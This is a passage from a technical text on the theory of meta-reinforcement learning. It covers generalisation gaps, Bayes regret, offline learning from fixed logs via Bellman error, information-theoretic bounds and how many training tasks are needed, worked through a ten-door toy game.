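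Whether missing doors lead to failure depends on what the agent does after trying the doors in its training sample. Suppose a sample of five tasks covers four different doors. If the agent opens those four without success, it has six openings left and a history that no training task could have produced. The rule's choices from then on cannot affect its training return. Its test return is 0.40 if it reopens the same four doors, 0.68 if it guesses at random, and 1 if it moves on to untried doors. The empirical meta-objective gives all three rules the same score, so the one that training produces depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the training algorithm.

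The agent's belief becomes undefined at the same point. An agent that takes the sample as its prior gives the six missing doors probability zero, so after four misses every door has probability zero and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Adding one imaginary task for each door fixes this. The agent then tries the four familiar doors first and the other six afterwards, and finds the prize in every task. For tasks with continuous parameters, Rimon and colleagues do something similar by replacing each training task with a narrow normal distribution centred on it.

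Tamar and colleagues prove a lower bound with tasks that correspond to the binary strings of length $H$. In each task the trajectory very probably spells out the task's string, and only the last action affects the cost, so the agent has no second try. Even a sample of $2^H$ tasks, as many as there are strings, will miss some strings, about 37% of them if all are equally likely. On a missing task, the policy that was best on the sample has no sound basis for choosing its last action, and the probability that it chooses wrongly does not become negligible.

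Ghosh and colleagues observed a gap of this kind on Maze, one of the computer-generated games in the Procgen benchmark. They trained a standard policy-gradient method, PPO, on only 50 levels. Its return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random initial policy. Their own method, which trains four policies on overlapping resamples of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing, avoided the decline. The result fits the door example, since policies trained on different levels will tend to disagree where the data don't determine the right action.

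### From the gap to suboptimality

A small gap means that the training return is a fair forecast. It does not yet show that $\hat\theta$ is a good choice. For that one needs its suboptimality, $J_q(\theta^*) - J_q(\hat\theta)$, where $\theta^*$ is now the best meta-parameter for the target distribution. Following Liu, add and subtract the empirical meta-objective at both meta-parameters:

$$J_q(\theta^*) - J_q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_q(\theta^*) - J_n(\theta^*)}_{A} + \underbrace{J_n(\theta^*) - J_n(\hat\theta)}_{B} + \underbrace{J_n(\hat\theta) - J_q(\hat\theta)}_{C}.$$

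Term $C$ is the gap at the learned rule, and term $A$ is the gap at $\theta^*$ with its sign reversed. Term $B$ is at most zero if training finds the best rule on the sample, and at most $\varepsilon$ if training stops at a rule whose objective on the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Without distribution shift, $A$ is zero in expectation because $\theta^*$ does not depend on the sample, so the expected suboptimality is at most the expected gap of the learned rule. Xu and Raginsky (2017) use the same step for supervised learning in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. For a particular sample, $A$ can differ from zero, but Hoeffding's inequality bounds it with high probability. The bound needs no correction for the number of candidate rules, because $\theta^*$ is fixed in advance. With 100 tasks and returns between 0 and 1, $A$ is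 at most 0.122 with probability 95%.

With distribution shift, the expected value of $A$ is $J_q(\theta^*) - J_p(\theta^*)$. This is positive whenever the best rule for the target tasks does worse in the training tasks than in the target tasks, and training may then reject that rule. Suppose the agent can either open one door or take a certain reward of 0.5, and a free note names a door. The note is right in 40% of the training tasks and in all of the target tasks. Following the note earns an average of 0.4 in training, so training selects the rule that takes the certain reward. This rule has no gap because it earns 0.5 in every task, but in the target tasks it earns half of what following the note would earn.

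The table applies the decomposition to this case and the two earlier ones, using expected values throughout. The shifted case assumes that exactly 40% of the sampled notes are right.

| Learned rule | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent door in five tasks, one opening | 0 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Only doors seen in five tasks, ten openings | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
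| Certain payment, with shifted notes | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

If there is no shift and training finds the best rule on the sample, $B$ is the negative of the hindsight gain. A large gap can therefore consist entirely of hindsight gain, as in the first row, or entirely of suboptimality, as in the second, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from a bound on the gap.

The third row shows why a one-sided bound is not enough under shift. Liu's main theorem bounds $J_n - J_q$ only from above, which limits $C$, but $C is already zero here. For the rule that trusts the note, $J_n - J_q$ is −0.60, which satisfies any upper bound of zero or more. $A$ is the same number with its sign reversed, so limiting it also requires a lower bound on $J_n - J_q$. Xu and Raginsky bound the absolute value of the expected gap, but only for data from a single distribution. Total variation also gives a bound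 in both directions. The event "the note is wrong" has probability 0.6 in training and 0 in the target tasks, so the total variation is 0.6, and with returns between 0 and 1 the expected value of $A$ is at most 0.6. This bound is valid but of little use to someone choosing between 0.5 and 1.

### Return compared with what

Suboptimality compares the learned rule with the best rule that the same design can represent. Much of the literature uses other yardsticks, and a good result on one of them may go with a poor result on another. Three comparisons are common:

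- training return against test return, for the same rule, which is the generalisation gap;
- test return against that of the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the Bayes regret;
- test return against that of an agent told which task it faces.

Tamar and colleagues and Rimon and colleagues prove their results for the Bayes regret. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, use a confusingly similar name, "Bayesian regret", for the shortfall from the agent told the task, and call the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy "Bayes-optimal regret". The door games keep the comparisons apart:

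| Rule | Openings | Training return | Test return | Bayes-optimal return | Return if told the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random door each time | 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| An untried door each time | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Only doors seen in five tasks | 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent door in five tasks | 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

An evaluator who looked only at the difference between training and test return would wrongly prefer the random rule, which has no gap but misses a third of the available return. The most-frequent-door rule has a sizeable gap, yet it is Bayes-optimal, because with one opening and ten equally likely doors no rule can do better than 0.10.

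Kleine Buening and colleagues give an exact relation between the last two comparisons. Write $V_{\text{told}}$ for the expected return of the best policy for each task, and $V_{\text{Bayes}}$ for the Bayes-optimal return. Then

$$V_{\text{told}} - J_p(\theta) = \left[V_{\text{told}} - V_{\text{Bayes}}\right] + \left[V_{\text{Bayes}} - J_p(\theta)\right].$$

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Gouverneur et al., 2022) calls the first bracket the minimum Bayesian regret. It does not depend on the learning algorithm, and more training tasks do not reduce it. With five openings it is 0.5, because even a perfect search reaches only half of the doors. With ten openings it is zero, although elimination needs 5.5 openings on average and an agent that knows the task needs only one. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) makes the same observation about rewards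 that record only success: a Bayes-optimal policy may match the informed one on return and still take more steps. Discounting makes the returns differ again, because it reduces the reward for later success. With $\gamma = 0.9$, elimination earns 0.65 on average and the informed agent earns 1.

The second bracket, the Bayes regret, includes both the suboptimality of $\hat\theta$ and the shortfall of the design's best meta-parameter. The plain gradient rule of the previous section has a ceiling of about 0.65, so it would keep a Bayes regret of about 0.35 even with no gap.

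### Bayes gap and posterior variance

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a similar split for prediction. Each task is an unknown function $f$. A transformer sees a context $D$ of examples, each an input with a noisy value of $f$, and predicts $f(x)$ for a new input $x$. The loss is the squared error. Once the context and the new input are known, $f(x)$ still has a posterior distribution with some mean $\mu$, and for any prediction $\hat y$

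$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - \hat y)^2 \mid D, x\right] = (\hat y - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\left(f(x) \mid D\right).$$

The cross term disappears because $f(x) - \mu$ averages to zero. Averaged over contexts and inputs, the first term is the Bayes gap, the model's distance from the Bayes-optimal predictor. The second is the posterior variance, which is the same for every model.

Suppose a model has to predict whether the prize is behind a given one of the ten doors, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, before anyone has opened a door. The posterior mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09. A model that answers 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, the sum of a Bayes gap of 0.16 and the variance. Better training can remove the Bayes gap, but only more context reduces the variance. After someone has opened five different doors, the variance averages 0.04 over the possible outcomes and the ten doors the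 model might be asked about.

Wakayama and Suzuki then bound the two parts separately. Their bound on the Bayes gap assumes a smooth Bayes-optimal predictor and a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. The bound has three terms. One falls as the network computes more features. Another grows with the number of features but shrinks with $mn$, the total number of examples. The last shrinks only with $n$, the number of tasks, so longer contexts cannot fully replace more tasks. For the posterior variance, they consider tasks of several types, such as linear and non-linear functions. Under conditions that make the types distinguishable, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the length of the context, and the remaining variance is at most the worst-case error of the best method for the true type.

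Their experiments used a GPT-2-style transformer and a mixture of two types of regression task for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal predictor exactly. The measured Bayes gap generally fell as $n$ and $m$ increased. A curve fitted using both variables explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for $n$ alone and 2% for $m$ alone. With enough pretraining, the transformer's error stayed close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. After a few examples, it also approached the error of a reference predictor given the task type. That reference predictor must still infer the function, so it is not equivalent to an agent given the task.

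The split does not carry over to reinforcement learning without modification. Wakayama and Suzuki note that it extends to a wider class of prediction losses, but a return is not a distance between predictions. For example, a policy that eliminates doors from door 1 upwards and one that eliminates them from door 10 downwards open different doors on nearly every step but earn the same return.

The larger obstacle is that their contexts come from a fixed random process, while an agent collects its own. The average posterior variance about the prize is 0.04 after five openings by elimination, but 0.08 if the agent opens door 1 five times. The variance therefore depends on the rule the agent follows, and training can change it. The relation between returns still holds for control. In that relation, the Bayes-optimal policy's return reflects its own exploration, and the learned rule's shortfall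 includes the loss from anything it failed to find out.

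## Learning from trajectories and learning from fixed datasets

An agent that collects its own experience can measure its performance by acting. Offline meta-reinforcement learning removes that option, because the adaptation rule must be learned only from the fixed dataset, or log, that a behaviour policy has already collected in each training task. This approach suits fields such as robotics and healthcare, where collecting data is expensive, as Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar point out in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020). But it also brings an indirect objective, an extra source of error within each task, and some failures that online training largely avoids.

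### Data that change with the policy, and data that do not

An agent's trajectories depend on its policy, so the distribution of the data changes with the task parameter, as Liu stresses. Online training can score a candidate rule directly by averaging the returns of new episodes played after adaptation. This average is an unbiased estimate of $J(\theta, M)$ and can be computed without knowing the transition probabilities. The drawback is that after each change to $\theta$, the old episodes come from a policy that the agent no longer follows.

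The same log can be used for every candidate policy, but its average return measures only the behaviour policy, which collected the data. Suppose the prize is behind door 4, each episode allows one opening, and the log holds 1,000 openings of door 1. The average return is 0, which is correct for a policy that always opens door 1 but not for one that opens door 4. Another million openings of door 1 would not show whether the prize is behind door 4 or door 7. Offline training therefore needs an objective that it can compute from recorded transitions, and a condition specifying which transitions the log must contain.

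### Bellman error in place of return

The usual substitute works with action values. Let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the highest expected return that an agent can still earn from step $h$ onwards if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $\gamma = 1$, these values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q^*_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s',a')\right],$$

where $Q^*_{H+1} = 0$. In the offline setting, the task parameter $\phi$ is a set of estimated values $Q_1, \dots, Q_H$, and the policy $\pi_\phi$ takes the action with the highest estimate. Write $V_{h+1}(s')$ for the largest estimate in state $s'$, and $\mu_h$ for the distribution of state-action pairs that the log contains at step $h$. The Bellman error is the average squared violation of the equation on logged pairs:

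$$\mathcal{E}(\phi) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_h}\left[\Big(Q_h(s,a) - r(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right]\Big)^2\right].$$

Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compare the Bellman error to the smooth losses used in place of the error count in classification. The Bellman error changes gradually, whereas the return jumps when two actions swap places in the ranking.

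The inner expectation over $s'$ is hard to estimate because a log normally records only one next state for each transition. Using that single state in the square adds the variance of $V_{h+1}(s')$ to the estimate, and this variance differs between candidates. For example, suppose the first step of a two-step episode leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the second gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The correct values are 0.5 at the start, 1 in A and 0 in B. Their Bellman error is zero, but their one-sample estimate averages 0.125. For the wrong values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, it averages only 0.0625, because the value of the next state varies less. Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate would therefore favour the wrong values, and more data would only make that choice more certain.

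The double-sampling estimator corrects this with a second next state $s''$, drawn independently after the same state and action:

$$\hat L(\phi, D) = \frac{1}{mH}\sum_{(s,a,r,s',s'',h)\in D}\left[\big(Q_h(s,a) - r - V_{h+1}(s')\big)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_{h+1}(s') - V_{h+1}(s'')\big)^2\right].$$

On average, half the squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance, so the second term cancels the variance that the first term adds. In the example, the estimate now averages 0 for the correct values and 0.031 for the wrong ones.

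Getting two next states requires a simulator, or a system that can return to an earlier state and try the same action again. A robot that has dropped a plate, for example, cannot return to the state before the drop. In the ten-door game one next state is enough, because nothing is random once the prize's location is fixed. In general, though, the second sample makes a large difference. Duan and colleagues prove that with double samples, minimising $\hat L$ comes close to the best value function in the chosen class, under almost no assumptions about the MDP or the log. They also show that with single samples, for any algorithm there is an MDP with $S$ states and a pair of value functions to choose between for which the excess Bellman error is at least of order $\min\{1, \sqrt{S}/m\}$. With $10^{12}$ states, choosing between two candidates can therefore take on the order of a million samples.

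Extra assumptions avoid that limit. Fitted Q-iteration works backwards from the last step, solving an ordinary regression problem at each step. It needs a class of value functions that is nearly complete, meaning that the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for any candidate at step $h+1$ lies close to some candidate at step $h$. Adding a function to the class at one step may therefore require more functions at every earlier step. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, observe that guarantees often require both mild distribution shift between the log and the policies of interest and conditions like near-completeness, which are stronger than assuming that the class contains the right answer.

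### From Bellman error to lost return

The concentrability coefficient $C$ measures that shift. It is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{P^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, step $h$ and state-action pair, where $P^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. With one opening, a log of random openings has $C = 10$, because a policy can open a given door with certainty while the log does so a tenth of the time. If the behaviour policy opened door 1 in 91% of episodes and each other door in 1%, $C$ would be 100. If it always opened the prize door, $C$ would be infinite, although simply copying it would be optimal. The coefficient has to cover every policy that the learner might end up with, including bad ones.

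Duan and colleagues use $C$ to turn Bellman error into lost return:

$$V^*_1(s_1) - V^{\pi_\phi}_1(s_1) \le 2H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{E}(\phi)}.$$

The left side compares the policy with the best one for that task, that is, with an agent told which task it faces. The factor $C$ is needed because errors that are rare in the log may be common under $\pi_\phi$.

The inequality is informative only when errors are very small. With ten openings and a log of random openings, $C$ is again 100, because an agent can find the prize at once and then open any given door at the second step, whereas only one logged episode in a hundred does so. Since the total reward is at most 1, the bound is informative only if $20\sqrt{100\,\mathcal{E}(\phi)}$ is below 1, which requires a Bellman error below 0.000025. The pair that determines $C$ is also irrelevant to the total reward, because the agent can earn nothing more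 after finding the prize.

### Error within a task and error across tasks

Liu's earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concerns ordinary offline learning. Liu later extends the objective to many tasks. The rule turns each log $D_i$ into a task parameter $\phi_i$, and the empirical objective averages $\hat L(\phi_i, D_i)$ over the $n$ training tasks. The population objective is the expected Bellman error in a new task, where the rule again receives a log of $m$ samples that has already been collected. The theory therefore doesn't cover exploration in the new task. Both objectives are losses, so the concern here is that the population value may exceed the empirical one.

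Each log now has two uses, since it determines $\phi_i$ and then scores it. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, bound the resulting gap for supervised meta-learning, with training and new tasks from the same distribution:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(\theta; D_{1:n})}{n}} + \mathbb{E}_M\left[\sqrt{\frac{2\delta^2\, I(\phi; D \mid M)}{m}}\right].$$

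The first term is the across-task error, which depends on the mutual information between the meta-parameter and all the training logs. The second is the within-task error, which depends on how much the task parameter reveals about the particular samples in its log, given the task. The constants $\sigma^2$ and $\delta^2$ limit how widely the losses vary. If a loss always lies in an interval of width $w$, both constants can be set to $w^2/4$, by Hoeffding's lemma.

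The one-opening game shows why more tasks cannot replace more data in each task. Suppose a fixed rule receives a log of ten random openings. It predicts a reward of 1 for a door that the log shows has the prize, and 0 for any other door. The rule always fits its log perfectly. But 35% of logs miss the prize, and the rule's squared error on a fresh random opening is then 0.1 on average, so the expected gap between its error on the log and on a fresh opening is 0.035. More tasks don't reduce this gap, but 40 openings per log reduce it to 0.0015. The within-task term for ten openings is 0.18, so the bound holds but is about five times the actual gap.

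Jose and Simeone also show that the within-task term disappears if the designer splits each log, using one part to produce $\phi$ and the other to score it. Online training does something similar when the agent plays fresh episodes after adaptation. But splitting leaves less data for adaptation. With only five of the ten openings, the rule finds the prize in 41% of tasks instead of 65%.

*Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) objects that the split result makes an unrealistic assumption, since $\phi$ depends on $\theta$, which training has fitted to the held-out parts. It also objects that with one sample per task, the bound would go to zero as $n$ grows, however noisy the tasks are. Neither objection seems decisive. The term $I(\theta; D_{1:n})$ already accounts for the information $\theta$ contains about the held-out samples. Noise raises the loss on both training tasks and new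 tasks, so it need not create a gap between them.

Liu combines both errors under a single square root and adds a KL term for distribution shift:

$$\sqrt{\frac{64H^2\left(I(\theta,\phi_{1:n};D_{1:n}) + D(P_{D_{1:n}}\,\|\,Q_{D_{1:n}})\right)}{nm}}.$$

The printed factor of $64H^2$ does not follow from the stated assumptions. Liu puts the loss between $-2H^2$ and $4H^2$, an interval of width $6H^2$, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\sigma^2 = 9H^4$ and the factor $2\sigma^2$ should be $18H^4$. The printed factor is larger only for $H = 1$. At $H = 10$, the printed factor is 6,400 and the corrected one is 180,000, and the corrected bound is 5.3 times the printed one. Restricting the estimated values to returns that are possible at each step would narrow the interval to $1.5H^2$ and reduce the factor to $1.125H^4$, which still grows with the fourth power of $H$.

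The denominator $nm$ is a more serious problem. The proof treats all $nm$ samples as independent, but samples from the same task are dependent. Suppose there is one training task with a long log of random openings, and the learned rule ignores any later log and always predicts that the prize is where it was in training. Its training error is 0. In a new task, the prize is elsewhere with probability 0.9, and two of the ten predictions are then wrong, so the expected error is 0.18 however long the training log was. The rule contains at most 2.30 nats of information about the log. With $m = 10{,}000$, the formula gives 0.12 with the printed constant and 0.06 with the corrected one, both below the true gap of 0.18.

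Liu's inequality limits training error minus new-task error, which is −0.18 here, so this example does not violate it. But the next step of the argument, from Bellman error to lost return, needs a limit on the opposite difference, and the example rules out that limit in the form given. Jose and Simeone's separate terms avoid the problem. For the same loss, and without distribution shift, their bound is

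$$\sqrt{\frac{18H^4\, I(\theta;D_{1:n})}{n}} + \mathbb{E}_M\left[\sqrt{\frac{18H^4\, I(\phi;D\mid M)}{m}}\right].$$

Because the lost return depends on the square root of the Bellman error, the bound on it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of tasks, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many tasks. In the example with ten openings, getting the bound below 1 would take about 660 trillion tasks, or 41 trillion with the narrower interval. This assumes $C = 100$, no training or within-task error, and a meta-parameter that retains just 2.3 nats about its training tasks. The inequalities show which quantities matter, but they are far too loose to certify an agent.

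### Logs that cannot tell tasks apart

Even good coverage within each task would not be enough if the agent has to work out which task it faces. Dorfman and colleagues use logs from ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on its own task, to train an agent that must explore a new task by itself. In the earlier half-circle example, each logged agent has learned to walk straight to its own goal, so once trained, none of them searches the arc as the new agent must.

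Suppose one log contains only successful openings of door 4 and another only successful openings of door 7. The logs could come from two tasks with one prize each, or from a single task with prizes behind both doors and two different behaviour policies. Dorfman and colleagues call data ambiguous when a single MDP can explain the logs of two tasks. A network could not learn to distinguish the tasks even from infinite logs of this kind. Assuming exactly one prize per task would resolve the ambiguity, but a neural network does not start with that assumption.

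There is no ambiguity if, for every pair of tasks, the two logs share a state-action pair whose reward or transitions differ between the tasks. Adding an opening of door 4, with no prize behind it, to the second log would meet this condition. Tasks with dense rewards, such as running at a target speed, usually meet it because almost every step gives information about the task, but tasks with a reward in only one location often don't.

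The same logs also distort the learned values. Dorfman and colleagues add VariBAD's belief to each logged state and apply standard off-policy algorithms, which can learn from other policies' data. This requires the logged rewards to match, on average, the rewards expected under the belief. They prove that the rewards match when one policy, choosing its actions from the history alone, collects whole trajectories in tasks drawn at random. The rewards don't match if each task has its own expert. In the goal-seeking logs of the door game, the first opening always finds the prize, so opening any door appears to be worth 1 when it is worth 0.1.

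One remedy, policy replaying, changes how the data are collected. For each trajectory in a task, the designer picks one of the behaviour policies at random, including those trained on other tasks. The expert for door 7 then also plays in the task with the prize behind door 4, and finds door 7 empty. Since every task has the same mixture of policies, the choice of door no longer reveals the task.

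Replaying cannot repair an existing log, but relabelling can achieve the same effect if tasks differ only in their rewards and the designer knows the reward functions. Relabelling copies a trajectory from one task into another and recalculates its rewards. This works for the doors when each episode has one opening. In the ten-opening game, finding the prize also changes the state to "found", so changing only the rewards would leave a record of an agent that found a prize behind an empty door.

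In experiments, as the theory predicts, performance on new tasks was poor without the remedies in the domains with sparse differences between tasks, and the remedies had little effect in the others. On the half-circle, an agent trained without relabelling believed that the goal was at the first point of the arc it visited. With relabelling, the agent searched the arc in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. It also collected more reward than PEARL, which draws one guess about the task per episode, even though PEARL could train online.

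The variety of the logs still made a large difference. When a simulated four-legged robot had to find a goal on the half-circle, its average return was 172 with logs that started from positions all over the area and 99 with logs that always started from the same position. Adding a more cautious offline algorithm raised these figures only to 176 and 112.

### Contexts that the agent collects itself

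Inference may fail even when the logs contain enough information to distinguish all the tasks. The agent is trained on context collected by the behaviour policies, but in a new task it collects the context itself and behaves differently from those policies.

In the door game, suppose the behaviour policy's first move is to open the door numbered one below the prize 90% of the time and a random door otherwise. The random openings make the tasks identifiable. Among logs that begin with door 3 and find it empty, the prize is behind door 4 in 92%, and a network trained on the logs will learn that probability. But if the new agent opens door 3 without knowing where the prize is and finds it empty, the probability of door 4 is only 1/9, so what the network learned about the logs does not apply to the agent.

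*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier remedies. CSRO penalises mutual information between the task representation $z$ and the logged states and actions. UNICORN trains $z$ to help predict the next state and reward, so that it captures what the task does instead of what the behaviour policy did. In the door example, CSRO's penalty discourages the network from using the choice of door 3 as a clue, but also from recording which door was empty. UNICORN's prediction objective does not remove the false clue, because the choice of door 3 does predict the prize in the logs. Policy replaying would remove the clue, since the same mixture of policies would then produce the logs in every task.

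The new method, temporal consistency, asks for prediction several steps ahead. One network averages over the context to produce $z$, and another compresses each state into a vector $x_t$. Starting from $x_t$, a model that also receives $z$ and the logged actions predicts the next five compressed states $\hat x$ and rewards $\hat r$, feeding each predicted state back in to get the next. Training minimises

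$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\gamma^k\left[\left\|\hat x_{t+k+1} - x_{t+k+1}\right\|^2 + \left(\hat r_{t+k} - r_{t+k}\right)^2\right].$$

A mistake about the task may have little effect over one step but build up over five. The reward term is there partly to stop the network from mapping every state to the same vector, which would make the states trivial to predict. The full method adds a contrastive loss, which pushes the representations of different tasks apart, and then learns a policy with a standard offline algorithm.

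Nakhaei and colleagues also bound the difference between a policy's true value and the value that the learned model predicts for it. Write $\varepsilon^R$ and $\varepsilon^P$ for the largest errors in rewards and transitions. Each is a sum of three parts, from compressing the state, from fitting the model and from inferring the task. The difference is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon^P.$$

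With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting used in the experiments, a transition error of 0.01 adds 99 to the bound, while the highest possible value is 100. Separating the sources of error is more useful than the bound itself. Task inference was the largest source in most experiments when error was measured on average instead of in the worst case.

The hardest tests used Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. Its ML10 benchmark has ten training environments and its ML45 benchmark has 45, and each has five other environments for testing. The agent was not told which environment it was in and had to infer this as it acted. The table gives average success rates over six training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The comparison rows show the best other method in each column.

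| Benchmark | Method | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML10 | Temporal consistency | 83.5% ± 6.1 | 15.0% ± 3.9 |
| ML10 | Best comparison | 44.4% ± 4.2 | 5.5% ± 4.9 |
| ML45 | Temporal consistency | 58.7% ± 4.0 | 24.0% ± 6.7 |
| ML45 | Best comparison | 42.4% ± 2.1 | 18.3% ± 1.2 |

The advantage in new environments is clear on ML10, but the intervals overlap on ML45. These intervals reflect variation between training runs and give little indication of how the result would change with five other test environments. With more training environments, the gap between training and test success fell from about 69 points to 35, mostly because training success dropped by 25 points, while test success rose by 9. The version of UNICORN without a contrastive loss had a gap of only 12 points on ML45, but it succeeded less often than temporal consistency in both training and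 test environments.

Performance fell much less when the new tasks were variations on familiar ones. A simulated finger that had to spin an object at speeds between those in training did as well as on tasks from the training distribution, with returns of 948 and 943. For a walking robot with torso lengths and target speeds outside the training range, the return fell from 937 to 788.

### Imitating logged learning histories

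Another approach, algorithm distillation, avoids value estimates. The designer records entire training runs of a reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks, from its poor early episodes to its last. A transformer then learns, by supervised learning, to predict each action from everything that came before it in the run. In a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and it predicts each action from its own history in that task. The method needs neither a second next state nor a finite concentrability coefficient.

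The early failures are essential data. A model trained to imitate experts that go straight to the prize would open each door first with probability 1/10, and it would have no example to follow after an empty door. Complete runs by an agent that eliminates doors contain many examples of an empty door followed by a different choice. Such runs also avoid the false clues of the previous examples, because the agent starts each task without information about where the prize is, and its choices depend on the recorded history rather than on hidden information about the task. Keeping only the later part of each run, after the agent has found the prize, would remove this protection.

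For returns between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected return differs from the original algorithm's by at most the sum, over all steps, of the average total variation distance between their action probabilities on the original's histories. If the average is 0.01 at each of ten openings, the expected return differs by at most 0.1. A designer who has recorded the original's action probabilities can estimate this sum from logs of tasks kept out of training, without running the imitator. The earlier tools then apply, with each held-out task counting as one sample. A per-step error of 0.01 is far easier to achieve than the Bellman error of 0.000025 that the earlier argument required for the same ten openings.

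This guarantees a return close to that of the original algorithm, which may be far from Bayes-optimal. A perfect copy of the plain gradient learner from the earlier example succeeds only about 65% of the time, whereas a perfect copy of the agent that eliminates doors always finds the prize. The network from the earlier bandit experiment, which still adapted when the best options were reversed, had learned through this kind of imitation.

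## How many training tasks are needed

Suppose every new task comes from the training distribution, and the agent has unlimited time in each of $n$ training tasks. Given a bound on the Bayes regret, we can solve for the $n$ that makes the regret small enough, which below means at most a tenth of the highest possible return, with 95% confidence. The agent plays one episode of $H$ steps in the new task. If it plays $K$ episodes, $KH$ replaces $H$.

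### Counting policies

The simplest bound extends the earlier argument about a finite list of candidates. If states, actions and rewards can take only finitely many values, there are finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies. Call their number $N$, and let $B$ be the highest possible return. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all $N$ policies at once, limits the error of every training return to the same margin. Training may overrate the policy it picks by one margin and underrate the Bayes-optimal policy by another, so the regret is at most two margins:

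$$\text{regret} \le B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Tamar and colleagues call this bound trivial. It is weak because $N$ is so large. A policy needs an action for every history, and they estimate that there are roughly $(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{R}|)^H$ histories, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible rewards. With 3 states, 2 actions, 2 reward values and 5 steps, there are $12^5 = 248{,}832$ histories, so $N = 2^{248{,}832}$. The bound then requires about 34 million training tasks. A sixth step would multiply this by 12.

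A more careful count gives a smaller number of tasks, because a deterministic policy never reaches a history that contains an action it would not take. It only has to specify an action for each sequence of states and rewards. The example has 4,665 such sequences, which reduces the requirement to about 650,000 tasks. The requirement still grows exponentially, by a factor of about six with each further step.

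The ten-door game is much easier, because an agent that is still searching has seen only empty doors. A deterministic policy is therefore a list of ten doors. There are $10^{10}$ possible lists, so the bound requires about 5,300 tasks, though far fewer are enough. A policy with a perfect training return finds the prize behind every door in its sample, so its regret is at most the share of doors that the sample missed. With 31 tasks, at least 95% of samples miss no more than one door.

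### A problem that needs exponentially many tasks

The exponential growth is unavoidable in some cases, as the lower bound mentioned earlier shows. It uses one task for each binary string of length $H$. Each task is an MDP with a start state and then two states for each step, labelled 0 and 1. Whatever the agent does, at each step it moves to the state that matches the next digit of the task's string with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and to the other state with probability $\varepsilon$. At the end it chooses between two actions. A fixed function $g$ of the string determines which action earns 1, and the other earns 0.

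An agent that knows $g$ can read the string and act on it. It misreads a digit with probability at most $\varepsilon H$, so its return is close to 1 for small $\varepsilon$. A learner must learn $g$ from its training tasks. If coin flips determine $g$, a sample of $2^H$ tasks contains no information about the right action for the roughly 37% of strings it misses. Any learner gets half of these wrong on average, for a regret of about 0.18. Reducing the expected regret to 0.1 takes about 1,650 tasks for $H = 10$ and 1.7 million for $H = 20$.

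The policy that is best on the sample can do worse than guessing. It treats a string that was not in the sample as a misreading of a similar string that was. If the right action depends on whether the string has an even number of ones, changing a single digit changes the right action. For $H = 10$, this policy is therefore wrong on nearly every string missing from the sample, and its regret is about 0.37.

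This is a worst case, since nothing about one string helps with another and the agent gets only one try. A second episode would let it correct a wrong choice, as a later section discusses. But some restriction on the problem or the policy is always necessary. Tamar and colleagues give an example with two actions, each giving a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One policy tries both and repeats the better one, getting an average of 2/3 per step from then on. Another policy could memorise the pairs of rewards from training, then repeat the better action for those pairs and the worse one for any other pair. It does equally well in training but averages only 1/3 per step in new tasks, however many training tasks there were.

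### Stability through policy regularisation

Tamar and colleagues' main result does not count policies at all. It relies on algorithmic stability, meaning that removing one training task hardly changes how the resulting policy performs. Let $\beta$ be the largest change this can cause in the policy's return in any task. By a theorem that Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the generalisation gap is at most

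$$2\beta + (4n\beta + B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This goes to zero only if $\beta$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

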